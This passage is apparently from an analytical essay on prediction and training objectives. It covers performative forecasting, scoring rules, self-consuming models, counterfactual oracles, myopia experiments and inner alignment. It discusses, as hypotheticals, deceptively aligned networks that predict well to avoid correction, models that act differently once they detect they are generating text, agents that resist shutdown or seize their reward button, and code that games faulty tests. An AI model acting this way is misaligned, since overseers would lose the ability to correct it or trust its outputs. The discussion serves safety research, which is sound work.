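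Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point that avoids probabilities of 0 and 1, some pattern of influence lets another report score higher. This can happen even when the fixed point is unique and changing the forecast changes the true probabilities by a smaller amount. Their proof starts with a world in which the true probabilities always match the forecast. The expected score in that world is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so some forecasts score higher than the chosen fixed point. Weakening the influence slightly leaves that point as the only fixed point, but changes the scores so little that one of those other forecasts still scores higher.

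They also show that such cases are the norm. If the pattern of influence is a random smooth function, drawn from a distribution that doesn't favour special values, then with probability one, any best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is not a fixed point. Exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a fixed point at exactly 0.5 under the quadratic rule.

### Limiting the error by choosing the rule

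Setting the derivative above to zero gives the size of the error:

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

For the quadratic rule this is $s(p-0.5)$ in the worked case, so the error is at most $s/2$. A designer who wants a smaller error needs a rule with a small ratio of $G'$ to $G''$. With $G(p)=e^{Kp}$, the ratio is $1/K$ for every $p$. At $K=20$ and $s=0.4$, the best report is 0.633 and the actual probability is 0.613, an error of 2 percentage points, compared with 12 under the quadratic rule.

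For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules of this kind to make the error as small as desired, provided that the influence has a known limit. But these rules penalise errors very unevenly. At $K=20$, the penalty for a small error is about 28 times as large when the true probability is near two-thirds as when it is near one-half. At $K=100$, which reduces the error to 0.4 points, the ratio is about 17 million. A model trained on such a score might learn almost nothing about probabilities near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

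With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on the influence. The smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so changing the loss can't solve the problem when predictions influence outcomes.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld's team generated random linear patterns of influence over five outcomes and computed the best report under the quadratic rule. Over 948 cases, the reported distribution was on average 0.10 from the actual distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. In these toy cases, random numbers determine how strongly forecasts influence outcomes, so the results give little idea of the errors to expect from a real forecast about a bank.

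### Training that treats the outcome as given

A forecaster who reports 0.80 in the case with $s=0.4$ has taken account of how $f$ responds to the report. Ordinary training doesn't do this. The model publishes a forecast, an outcome occurs, and the training program computes how the loss *on that outcome* would change if the forecast were slightly different. By then the outcome is a fixed entry in a dataset. Averaged over outcomes, the gradient is only the first term of the derivative above,

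$$G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big),$$

which is zero exactly at fixed points when $G''$ is positive. The second term, the gain from moving the truth, has dropped out. Machine-learning engineers call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation doesn't follow the effect of the forecast on the outcome.

If a model starts by reporting 0.80 at $s=0.4$, the actual probability is 0.68. Retraining on the new data moves the report to 0.68, which changes the actual probability to 0.632. The next two reports are 0.632 and 0.613, and the sequence converges to 0.6. A forecaster that accounted for its report's effect on the outcome when optimising its score would stay at 0.80, even with the same scoring rule and in the same world.

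This distinction matters most for Janus's argument. A proper score creates an incentive to influence outcomes whenever influence is possible, but that incentive never enters an update that treats each batch of data as given. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) assume that a pure predictor is myopic in this sense, meaning that it doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. The update rule supports this assumption about the training signal, but the network could still learn to behave differently.

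Accuracy after retraining doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the bank-run example, retraining moves the forecast to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above. A model that starts at 0.61 instead of 0.59 therefore ends up helping to cause a run instead of helping to prevent one. Nothing in the procedure favours a run, so Oesterheld and colleagues consider retraining safer than optimising the choice of fixed point, but someone still has to check which fixed point the forecasts are approaching.

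Retraining may also fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges quickly if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge, as in one of their examples, where the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one-half and 1 otherwise. No forecast is accurate, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

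Such jumps occur in practice when an institution acts on a threshold. For example, schools may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, handle these cases by allowing a random mixture of models. A learning algorithm has no regret if its average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model on the same data. They show that a uniform mixture of all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions. Gradient descent has no regret when the loss is convex.

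In the threshold example, a learner that fits all past outcomes instead of only the latest will hover around one-half, the best single forecast when about half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. But a forecast just above one-half leads to a 0, and one at or just below it leads to a 1, so each forecast is off by about one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with a stronger benchmark that is given $f(p)$ at every step, and show that the learner's average regret against it vanishes exactly when its average prediction error vanishes. They also find that prediction markets come close to fixed points if no single trader has much weight, since a small trader gains little by moving the outcome.

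### Procedures that restore the incentive

The gain from influence returns when any part of training compares forecasts by the scores they received. Oesterheld and colleagues give several examples. A policy gradient with the score as its reward favours forecasts that scored well, including those that did so by changing the outcome. A table of each forecast's average score would likewise favour 0.80 at $s=0.4$, as would a search over training settings that keeps the learner with the best accumulated score.

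A company might use reinforcement learning to train a forecasting model, with a proper score as the reward. If the questions concern past events, the forecasts can't affect the answers, and the best policy is to forecast honestly. If the company publishes the forecasts and waits for the outcomes before scoring them, the same reward favours forecasts that shift the outcomes in ways that raise the score.

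Krueger and colleagues, whose toy recommender appeared earlier, designed two simple tests to detect when this happens. They call the change a learner causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learning algorithm would find that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

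In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the first number's entire variance from the next step's loss. The model trained with ordinary gradient descent still learned to predict zero.

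The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations, the learners often came to make the bad prediction that improved their later performance. The loss function had not changed, but the outer loop selected learners by performance, and those that had made their own data easier performed better.

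The second test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. The agent's training counted only the immediate reward, so the designers intended it to defect. It defected without an outer loop, but often cooperated with population-based training, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

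In one variant, cooperation arose without an outer loop. The variant used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, and gave no weight to future rewards. Three of its five runs still kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its moves cooperates mostly after it has just cooperated, so its estimated reward for cooperating includes the benefit of the previous move. A designer therefore can't assume that an algorithm with a short-sighted objective will behave short-sightedly.

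In the toy recommender, population-based training increased the changes in users only when the learners' accuracy was above 60%. Less accurate learners trained this way changed users less than learners trained without it, so a test on weak models could have missed the problem.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its future data then leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, though with ten learners and the shortest interval the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in the recommender, and it can't be used when all the learners share one world, as language models share the web.

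### Outputs that return as training data

Influence can also build up across generations of models. Suppose a model produces outputs of types A and B equally often, and people keep 60% of the As and 40% of the Bs. Engineers then refit the model to exactly what people kept. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so A's share rises from 50% to 60%, then to 69%, and reaches 98.3% after ten rounds. The drift comes from the selection between rounds, since the model is trained only to predict in each round, as it is when it imitates its own successes.

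Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this process in general in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for a request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on it. In their model, a user picks each image $x$ from the options with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ measures how much people like the image.

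As the number of options grows, one round of refitting turns the distribution $p_t$ into

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y)}\big]}.$$

After $t$ rounds, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to rescaling. This is the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with $\beta=1/t$. Ten rounds of prediction on curated data therefore have the same effect as maximising people's approval with $\beta=0.1$, although the training program never receives a reward. The change is slower when people choose from only a few outputs at a time. If they choose from four images, for example, no image can become more than four times as probable in one round. The expected value of $e^{r(x)}$ still rises until only the best-liked outputs remain.

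Fresh human data limits the effect. If half the training data in the example with A and B always comes from the original 50/50 source, A's share settles at 59.3%. If only a tenth does, it settles at 86.6%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded divergence of its reference distribution when each round includes real data, but the average reward still ends up higher than at the start. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that ordinary curation steadily raised the share of aeroplanes, the simulated users' favourite class. When some curators were malicious, adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

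People's tastes may change as well. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that preferences drift towards the model's current outputs. If the model trains only on curated outputs, an output with a large enough head start eventually displaces all others, and users come to prefer it. Almost any output could do this, depending on the starting point. With enough reference data in the training mix, the system instead converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. For moderately sharp preferences, however, their bound on the effect of one round guarantees this only if curated outputs make up less than 1% of the training data. The true threshold may be much higher.

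Some writers who accept Janus's account of simulators conclude that a predictor comes to resemble an agent when its predictions influence what it predicts. They borrow from active inference, a theory of the brain in which an organism reduces its prediction errors either by improving its model of the world or by acting on the world. Suppose a language model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Students learn it from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blog posts, which enter the next training corpus. Even if the model has no goals, training then reinforces the computation that produced the explanation, because that computation now predicts more of the text. The loop is slow while developers train new models only occasionally, but continual training or live access to the web would speed it up.

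The argument is right that prediction on each dataset doesn't rule out selection from one dataset to the next. But feeding a model's outputs back into its training data doesn't by itself give the process a direction. If people kept As and Bs at equal rates, a model that started at 50/50 would stay there under exact refitting, and random variation between samples would move it in no consistent direction. The direction comes from people's choices about what to keep, so the process favours text that people copy, whether or not that text makes the world more predictable. A drift towards predictability needs another mechanism, such as an outer loop that keeps the models with the lowest loss on text written after their release.

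Such a lineage of models resembles an agent in that its outputs become more common because of their consequences. Flattering or alarming text might spread this way without any plan. This can't happen within a single training run on a fixed corpus, so Janus's argument holds for each run but doesn't extend to the series.

### Removing the gain from influence

One remedy is to score a forecast only when nobody has read it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this design, which they called a counterfactual oracle, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A device randomly hides a small share of the answers. The oracle receives a score for a hidden answer once the outcome is known, and none for an answer that people see. It has no information in advance about which answers the device will hide, so its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

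This completely removes the gain from influence if the hiding works, but the answer may no longer be accurate for the people who do read it. Suppose a run on the newspaper's bank has a probability of 0.2 when the newspaper prints no forecast. A counterfactual oracle will predict 0.2, and the probability will drop to 0.158 once readers see that forecast. The error grows with the forecast's influence. The method also yields training data only from the hidden answers, which is a drawback if people need most of the forecasts, and it can't cover other systems whose published predictions affect the same event.

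In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson studies a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each available action and then picks one. A single predictor scored on accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards the action with the most predictable result. Hudson instead has two predictors compete, giving each its own score minus the other's, and proves that this removes the incentive to influence the choice.

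This helps because the uncertainty term in the quadratic loss, $2q(1-q)$, is the same for both forecasters and cancels in the difference between their losses. In the case with $s=0.4$, suppose that both forecasters report 0.6 and that people respond to the average of their reports. If one forecaster changes its report by $d$, its loss exceeds its rival's by $2d^2(1-s)$, so any exaggeration now puts it at a disadvantage. The accurate report is the equilibrium for every $s$ below 1.

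The rule removes the preference for predictable outcomes, but it doesn't make the forecasters prefer good ones, and competition can still determine what happens to the bank. If readers average two forecasts in the newspaper example, a forecaster who says 0.1 can't lose to any rival. Against a rival who says 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the actual probability is 0.476, which is closer to 0.1. The competitors therefore settle on 0.1, which is good for the bank, but if the tipping point were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same reasoning would lead them to 0.9.

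Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a broader design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One component generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty as probabilities. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain, whereas a base model learns to continue it. Scientist AI's answer to a question about a popular myth should therefore reflect whether the myth is true. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

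A system that only reports its beliefs has no goal in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't determine what it should believe about events that depend on its report. In the bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if published. The designers would have to make the question more specific, for example by asking what would happen if the report were never published, but this approach has the same drawbacks as the counterfactual oracle.

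Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the probability is too high. The problem is smaller here because the guardrail predicts what would happen if the action went ahead, and its forecast mainly affects whether the action goes ahead. However, when the guardrail blocks an action, developers cannot observe whether the forecast was right. If they later retrain the guardrail on recorded outcomes, the records will cover only the actions it allowed.

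## What the training objective leaves open about the network's internal goals

Log loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns in the contexts of the training data, so two networks that assign the same probabilities there have the same loss, whatever calculations they use and however they behave elsewhere. Suppose a corpus contains every addition problem with numbers below 100. One network might store all the answers and another might learn to add. Both would have the same loss on the corpus, but they would differ on 345 + 678. Janus acknowledged that many rules can fit the training data equally well and make different predictions outside it.

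The argument about incentives in the earlier sections is about the training objective. Many different networks can achieve low loss on that objective, and whether the argument's conclusions apply to a trained network depends on which of them gradient descent finds.

### Predictors, imitators and simulators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the prediction task should make us expect something quite unlike a human mind. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone writing "8633, 89, 97" can start with 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor gets 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest.

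If each number is one token and the smaller prime always comes first, a network that gives equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes has a loss of log 21, or 3.04 nats, on "89", while a network that can factorise has a loss of zero. With primes hundreds of digits long, the task is hopeless in practice, as Yudkowsky agrees, but any progress on it would still lower the log loss. A predictor can therefore keep lowering its loss after it has become more capable than the people who wrote the text.

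A person can make a mistake without effort, but predicting that mistake requires knowing the person well. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who gets every error of an error-prone character right without being error-prone herself. Predictors also have less time than writers. A person can spend an hour on a rap battle, while a language model has to predict each word in a fixed number of computational steps.

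The list of primes would be much easier for a GAN's generator, which could choose two primes, multiply them and write out all three numbers, leaving the discriminator no error to detect. When someone samples from a base model that can't factorise, it writes a number that looks like a product and then has to guess the factors, so most of its triples are false. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* makes the general point that a system can be very good at prediction and very bad at generating plausible text. A perfect predictor would have no such gap, because its rollouts would have the same distribution as the data, but a real network can have one wherever the text is easier to write than to predict.

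Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators, and that it would be surprising if they thought as humans do. Reviewers objected that the post's title makes a claim about the networks, while its argument concerns their training task. One added that the lowest possible loss is little guide to what a network of limited size can achieve. Defenders replied that the argument only requires the loss to keep rewarding improvement at the human level, and the primes example shows that it does. The argument refutes the claim that training on human text must stop at human ability. It doesn't establish how a network makes its predictions, and the difference between the task and being human is only moderate evidence that the network's solution differs from human thought.

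The critic who raised the hash example against Janus's essay also compared a language model to an actor. An actor playing a historical figure thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be hard, and may solve a problem with modern knowledge before working out how the character would have reached the answer. Much of that work isn't a simulation of the character, and the critic expected the same of a language model.

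Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time, and he suggested "prediction objective" as a better name. But he thought the critic had missed the surprising development Janus was describing, that training on this objective copies intelligence from data. Davis also rejected the idea that gradient descent tries, and fails, to transfer a goal from the loss function to the network. In his account, gradient descent fits a curve to a large set of inputs and outputs, adjusting a function to make its outputs less wrong.

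Much of the dispute is resolved if "simulation" means only repeated sampling, as Janus's defenders proposed. The critic replied that this definition would also cover AlphaZero, which moves a game forward from state to state. A defender answered that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would not continue as he would. Predictive training produces a network that continues many different processes depending on its context, while AlphaZero's training leaves only the style of play that wins.

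Under that answer, the word "simulator" describes only a model's outputs. The critic had seen people infer from the word that language models could never outperform humans at a task, or that developers could safely make them as large as they liked. Neither conclusion follows. A base model can continue text by thousands of specialists, so its range of knowledge exceeds that of anyone it might be said to simulate. A claim that models are safe at any size would need evidence about the network's internal workings.

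### Computing for the benefit of later tokens

Experiments can test one aspect of those workings. The critic described next-token prediction as extremely myopic, and another commenter objected that the parameter updates run through the whole context. The commenter was describing how a transformer shares its calculations between positions, which Janus had already conceded in the note mentioned in the first section.

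At each token, a transformer computes a series of hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one for each layer of the network. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at a later token read the hidden states of earlier ones. The loss at token 10 therefore depends partly on what the network computed at token 3. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by treating the parameters as if each position had its own copy. With $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss $\ell$ over $n$ positions is

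$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the calculation at position $i$ for that position's own forecast, and the terms with $j>i$ improve it for later forecasts.

Earlier experiments had shown that information about later tokens can be read from hidden states, and there are two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will help later, even though it is of no use at that position. The alternative, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

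To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained networks without the terms for $j>i$. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but gradient descent no longer adjusted the earlier calculations to suit them. The researchers call this myopic training, and they call the loss it adds compared with ordinary training the myopia gap. A myopically trained network can only leave breadcrumbs, so a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

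Their first test was an artificial task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n.$$

When the switch is 0, the network only has to repeat $x_n$, but when it is 1, the network needs the sines of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network has great difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can compute one sine at each position and add up the stored values when it needs them. The sine of $x_n$ is never part of the answer at position $n$.

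The table shows the average error divided by $p$. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26 on this measure. The second column gives the probability that none of the next ten positions needs a particular sine.

| $p$ | Chance that a sine is never needed | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
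| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Networks given ordinary training solved the task, but those given myopic training did barely better than always outputting zero. In the ordinary networks, a linear readout of the first layer recovered the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier ones, as one would expect if the network computes each sine in advance. The same held even when nine in ten of the sines would go unused.

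The result was different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic version 3.40, and a third version that couldn't read earlier positions 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that came from reading earlier positions, which suggests that most of the useful information in the hidden states was breadcrumbs.

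They also measured how much accuracy on the current token the ordinary network lost by computing information for later tokens. They trained a second network that read its past hidden states from the ordinary network, which was already trained and frozen, so the second network could use all its own computation for the current token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

Pre-caching became more important in larger networks. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. However, Wu and colleagues started these runs from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, then trained them further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. A large network that has learned to rely on pre-caching may need more training than that to stop relying on it, so part of the growing gap could reflect the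 switch to myopic training. The largest model tested is also small by current standards.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the hidden states from before the output begins into a short code and measures how much information the code contains about later tokens in the output. On text generated from a formal grammar, this information declined steadily with distance, so any plan mainly concerned the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, the code remained informative about tokens much further ahead. The paper concludes that models trained on next-token prediction can behave non-myopically when the task requires it. However, this measurement can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because the hidden states may contain information about a later token that the network didn't compute in order to predict that token.

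Researchers can learn more by changing a hidden state and observing how the output changes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before it had written any of the second line, its hidden states already represented "rabbit" as a candidate for the final word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one that led up to "green". The model was therefore choosing earlier words to fit a word it had yet to write. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this ability came from predictive training alone.

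A poet who has chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme writes the middle of the line to lead there. Training on prediction would therefore encourage a network to represent likely rhymes early, because this improves its forecasts of the middle words. In pretraining, the representation of "rabbit" is a prediction of the rhyme the poet had planned. When someone samples from the network, the same representation functions as a plan because it helps to determine the words the network generates.

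### Why this doesn't reward changing the text

In pretraining, a calculation at one token can affect the loss at later tokens only through the hidden states, which later positions use. It can't affect that loss by changing the text, because the network's predictions don't determine which tokens come next.

In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the network has an instrumental control incentive on its own hidden states but not on the corpus. In the story about the ferry *Marigold*, the name appears in the first line and again 900 tokens later. Training can improve how the network stores the name in the first line, because this helps it predict the later mention, even if its forecast of the second line gets slightly worse.

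In a corpus of "L X", "R Y" and "R Z", the second token is harder to predict after R, and a network can prepare for that case before the first token appears. If the network's capacity is limited, this preparation might make its prediction of the first token slightly worse, but there is no reason to expect the error to favour L over R.

"Myopic" therefore has two meanings, and next-token training on fixed text is myopic only in the sense relevant to Janus's argument. Wu and colleagues suggest that networks whose training is also myopic in the other sense might be safer or easier to interpret, because they would compute at each token only what helps predict the next one. At GPT-2's scale, this training would increase the loss by 0.12 nats per token. The increase for a frontier model is unknown, but the trend in the Pythia models suggests it would be larger.

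Janus added a further caveat in another note. Log loss scores a forecast without regard to its consequences, so the network gains nothing by steering the world, but the objective may still favour instrumental behaviour inside the network, in the form of goal-directed computation that improves the forecast. For example, a network that has to predict a chess game may predict better if it searches through possible moves.

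### Goals that a network might learn

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the standard terms for this problem. Gradient descent searches for parameters that score well on an objective. Sometimes the network it finds is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches through possible outputs or plans and selects among them using its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective.

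A network's internal goal can differ from the training objective if both lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is always the only red object in sight. Training can't distinguish an agent that seeks the goal from one that seeks red objects, because both earn the same reward. Moving the goal next to a red fire extinguisher could reveal the difference, since the agent that seeks red objects might go to the extinguisher instead.

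A predictor could have the same problem. Suppose two networks have learned the L/R corpus. The first only calculates how likely each token is in the current context. The second works out which outputs would lead to the lowest total loss, using an accurate model of what its outputs affect. During pretraining, its outputs affect nothing, so it also gives L a probability of 0.5, and both networks have the minimum loss of 1.040 nats.

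When someone now samples from each network, the first writes L half the time. The second might notice that its outputs now determine the text, and that its total loss would be zero if it always wrote "L X" and predicted this with certainty. It would then steer towards text that is easy to predict. Janus listed this among the behaviours to expect from an agent that wanted to predict well, along with improving itself and resisting shutdown. Janus thought such behaviour would be very unexpected in GPT, because GPT doesn't generate rollouts during training.

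Without rollouts, training never reinforces the second network's steering, but it doesn't necessarily remove it either. If the additional reasoning doesn't affect any forecast during pretraining, the gradient of the loss neither strengthens nor weakens it. So the case for or against the second network has to rest on something other than its training loss.

There are several reasons to doubt that training would produce the second network. This network needs everything the first one has, plus a model of the effects of its own outputs and a procedure for using that model. These take up capacity that could have improved its forecasts. Engineers also commonly use weight decay, which slightly shrinks every parameter towards zero during training and tends to erode parts of the network that aren't useful. Finally, Davis describes training as curve fitting, which removes one common reason for expecting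 the second network, since a fitted curve needn't contain any representation of the error used to fit it.

These points make the second network less likely but don't rule it out. A fitted function can include a search procedure if search improves the fit, and a procedure that predicts chess players' moves by looking ahead already contains some of the second network's additional machinery. Weight decay would not remove parts that also help with ordinary forecasts. Nobody has shown how often gradient descent on a large corpus produces networks of the second kind.

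In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat prediction as a relatively promising target for inner alignment, because it is much simpler to specify than human values and so may be easier for a network to learn as intended. They also consider the possibility, known as deceptive alignment, that a network might acquire some unrelated goal and predict well only to keep training from changing its parameters. Such a network would have the same training loss as one that had learned the intended goal. Janus similarly noted that if GPT did develop preferences about the consequences of its outputs, there would be no clear reason for those preferences to concern text prediction.

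A difference between the two networks could only appear in unfamiliar contexts, and every rollout produces some. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* notes that Hubinger and colleagues discuss models that recognise when they are generating the text themselves. A model can be better at detecting strange text than at avoiding it, just as most people can recognise bad acting more easily than they can act. After a few of its own mistakes, a model may therefore have good evidence that no human wrote the context. Pretraining would not penalise a network for behaving differently from that point on, because pretraining contexts contain no such evidence.

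### Whether rewarded agents pursue reward

The same caution applies to reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner, who led the work on power-seeking described earlier and wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, had previously believed that trained agents try to maximise reward.

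Turner's argument starts from what the reward does in the training program. In REINFORCE, it only scales the update for each sample. The reward doesn't appear in the prompt or response, so a network can learn to find paths in the station task without representing it. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" because people associate rewards with pleasure and assume that anything that receives them must want more.

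Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The calculations active at the time are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns what the button does, training won't have reinforced seeking it. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want to control the button, to prevent other people from changing its goals. That would be a form of power-seeking, but the robot wouldn't be doing it for the reward.

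Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward, so the fact that it selects for agents with high reward doesn't show that those agents want reward. If the robot learns in a blue room, for example, one that pursued the sight of blue walls while clearing up would have earned the same reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people don't aim to have as many as possible.

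Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't contradict him, because they require the algorithm to account for every state, and an agent in the real world can't try everything. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much future reward each state can lead to, and passes high values back to the states that precede them. If an addictive drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, an agent following the table would eventually go there. An agent in the real world can avoid the drug, and training then never reinforces taking it.

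Whether the argument holds depends on the algorithm. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE, in which the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model of its environment and rewards. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. A clear example is an agent designed to use a learned model to choose the plan with the highest predicted reward.

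Language models complicate this because they are trained on human text before they are trained with reward. One commenter argued that people behave like model-based agents and that a network trained to imitate them may do the same, even if later training uses a policy gradient. Turner had already written in 2022 that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would form other goals before it could know about reward. A pretrained model's training text includes material about reinforcement learning, so thoughts about how to get a high score can occur from the start of reward training and be reinforced. He also suggested that a model might pursue reward because its training text says that clever AI systems do.

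Turner's 2022 essay contains another reason to take this possibility seriously. If one model learns many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, skill at mazes is reinforced only on mazes, while trying to work out what the scorer will reward can be reinforced on every task. Turner replies that doing each task as intended earns the same total reinforcement. That seems right when the scorer is always correct. When it isn't, a model that works out what the scorer will reward will earn more than one that does the task as intended, and training will favour it. Modern reinforcement learning covers a wide range of tasks with imperfect scorers, so conditions are less favourable to his conclusion than those he had in mind in 2022.

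By late 2025 he considered reward optimisers more likely than he had before, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce one spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if a model trained without any instruction to maximise reward preferred a higher reward signal to completing the task in more than 70% of cases, across a variety of tasks, and tried to influence the signal itself. A model that writes code to pass faulty tests would not count, because it may have learned that passing tests is the task.

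### From an incentive to a trained network

Turner noted that his point about reward also applies to loss signals, which change a network without specifying what it should value. A predictor therefore needn't want low loss, just as an agent trained on reward needn't want reward. This supports Janus's argument against the view that GPT is an agent whose only desire is to predict text. But it also means that the objective can't show that a network has no goals, since the network may acquire goals that aren't part of the objective.

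An incentive in the objective still helps predict the direction of training. When the model in the L/R task receives reward for its own texts, we can predict that it will come to favour L, even without knowing whether the network represents reward. This prediction holds only for contexts like those in training.

The training objective supports only a weaker prediction about behaviour it gives no incentive for. In pretraining on the L/R corpus, the fact that L makes the next token easier to predict never strengthens the model's tendency to write L. If a base model still wrote L too often in rollouts, the cause would have to be something else, such as a limited network, an imperfect fit or a learned goal. The lack of incentive makes such steering less likely, but the objective does not penalise steering that begins only after pretraining.

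This asymmetry justifies somewhat more suspicion of reward-trained agents than of base models. A reward-trained agent's objective encourages it to arrange easier tasks for itself, but a base model's objective can't explain the same behaviour, so a developer who finds it there should look for its origin in the data or in the network. Testing for it would require contexts in which a model that only forecasts text behaves differently from one that also steers it. For example, a developer could compare a model's forecasts on human text with its forecasts in matched contexts where it has good evidence that its own output will come next.

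## How predicting agents can produce goal-directed behaviour

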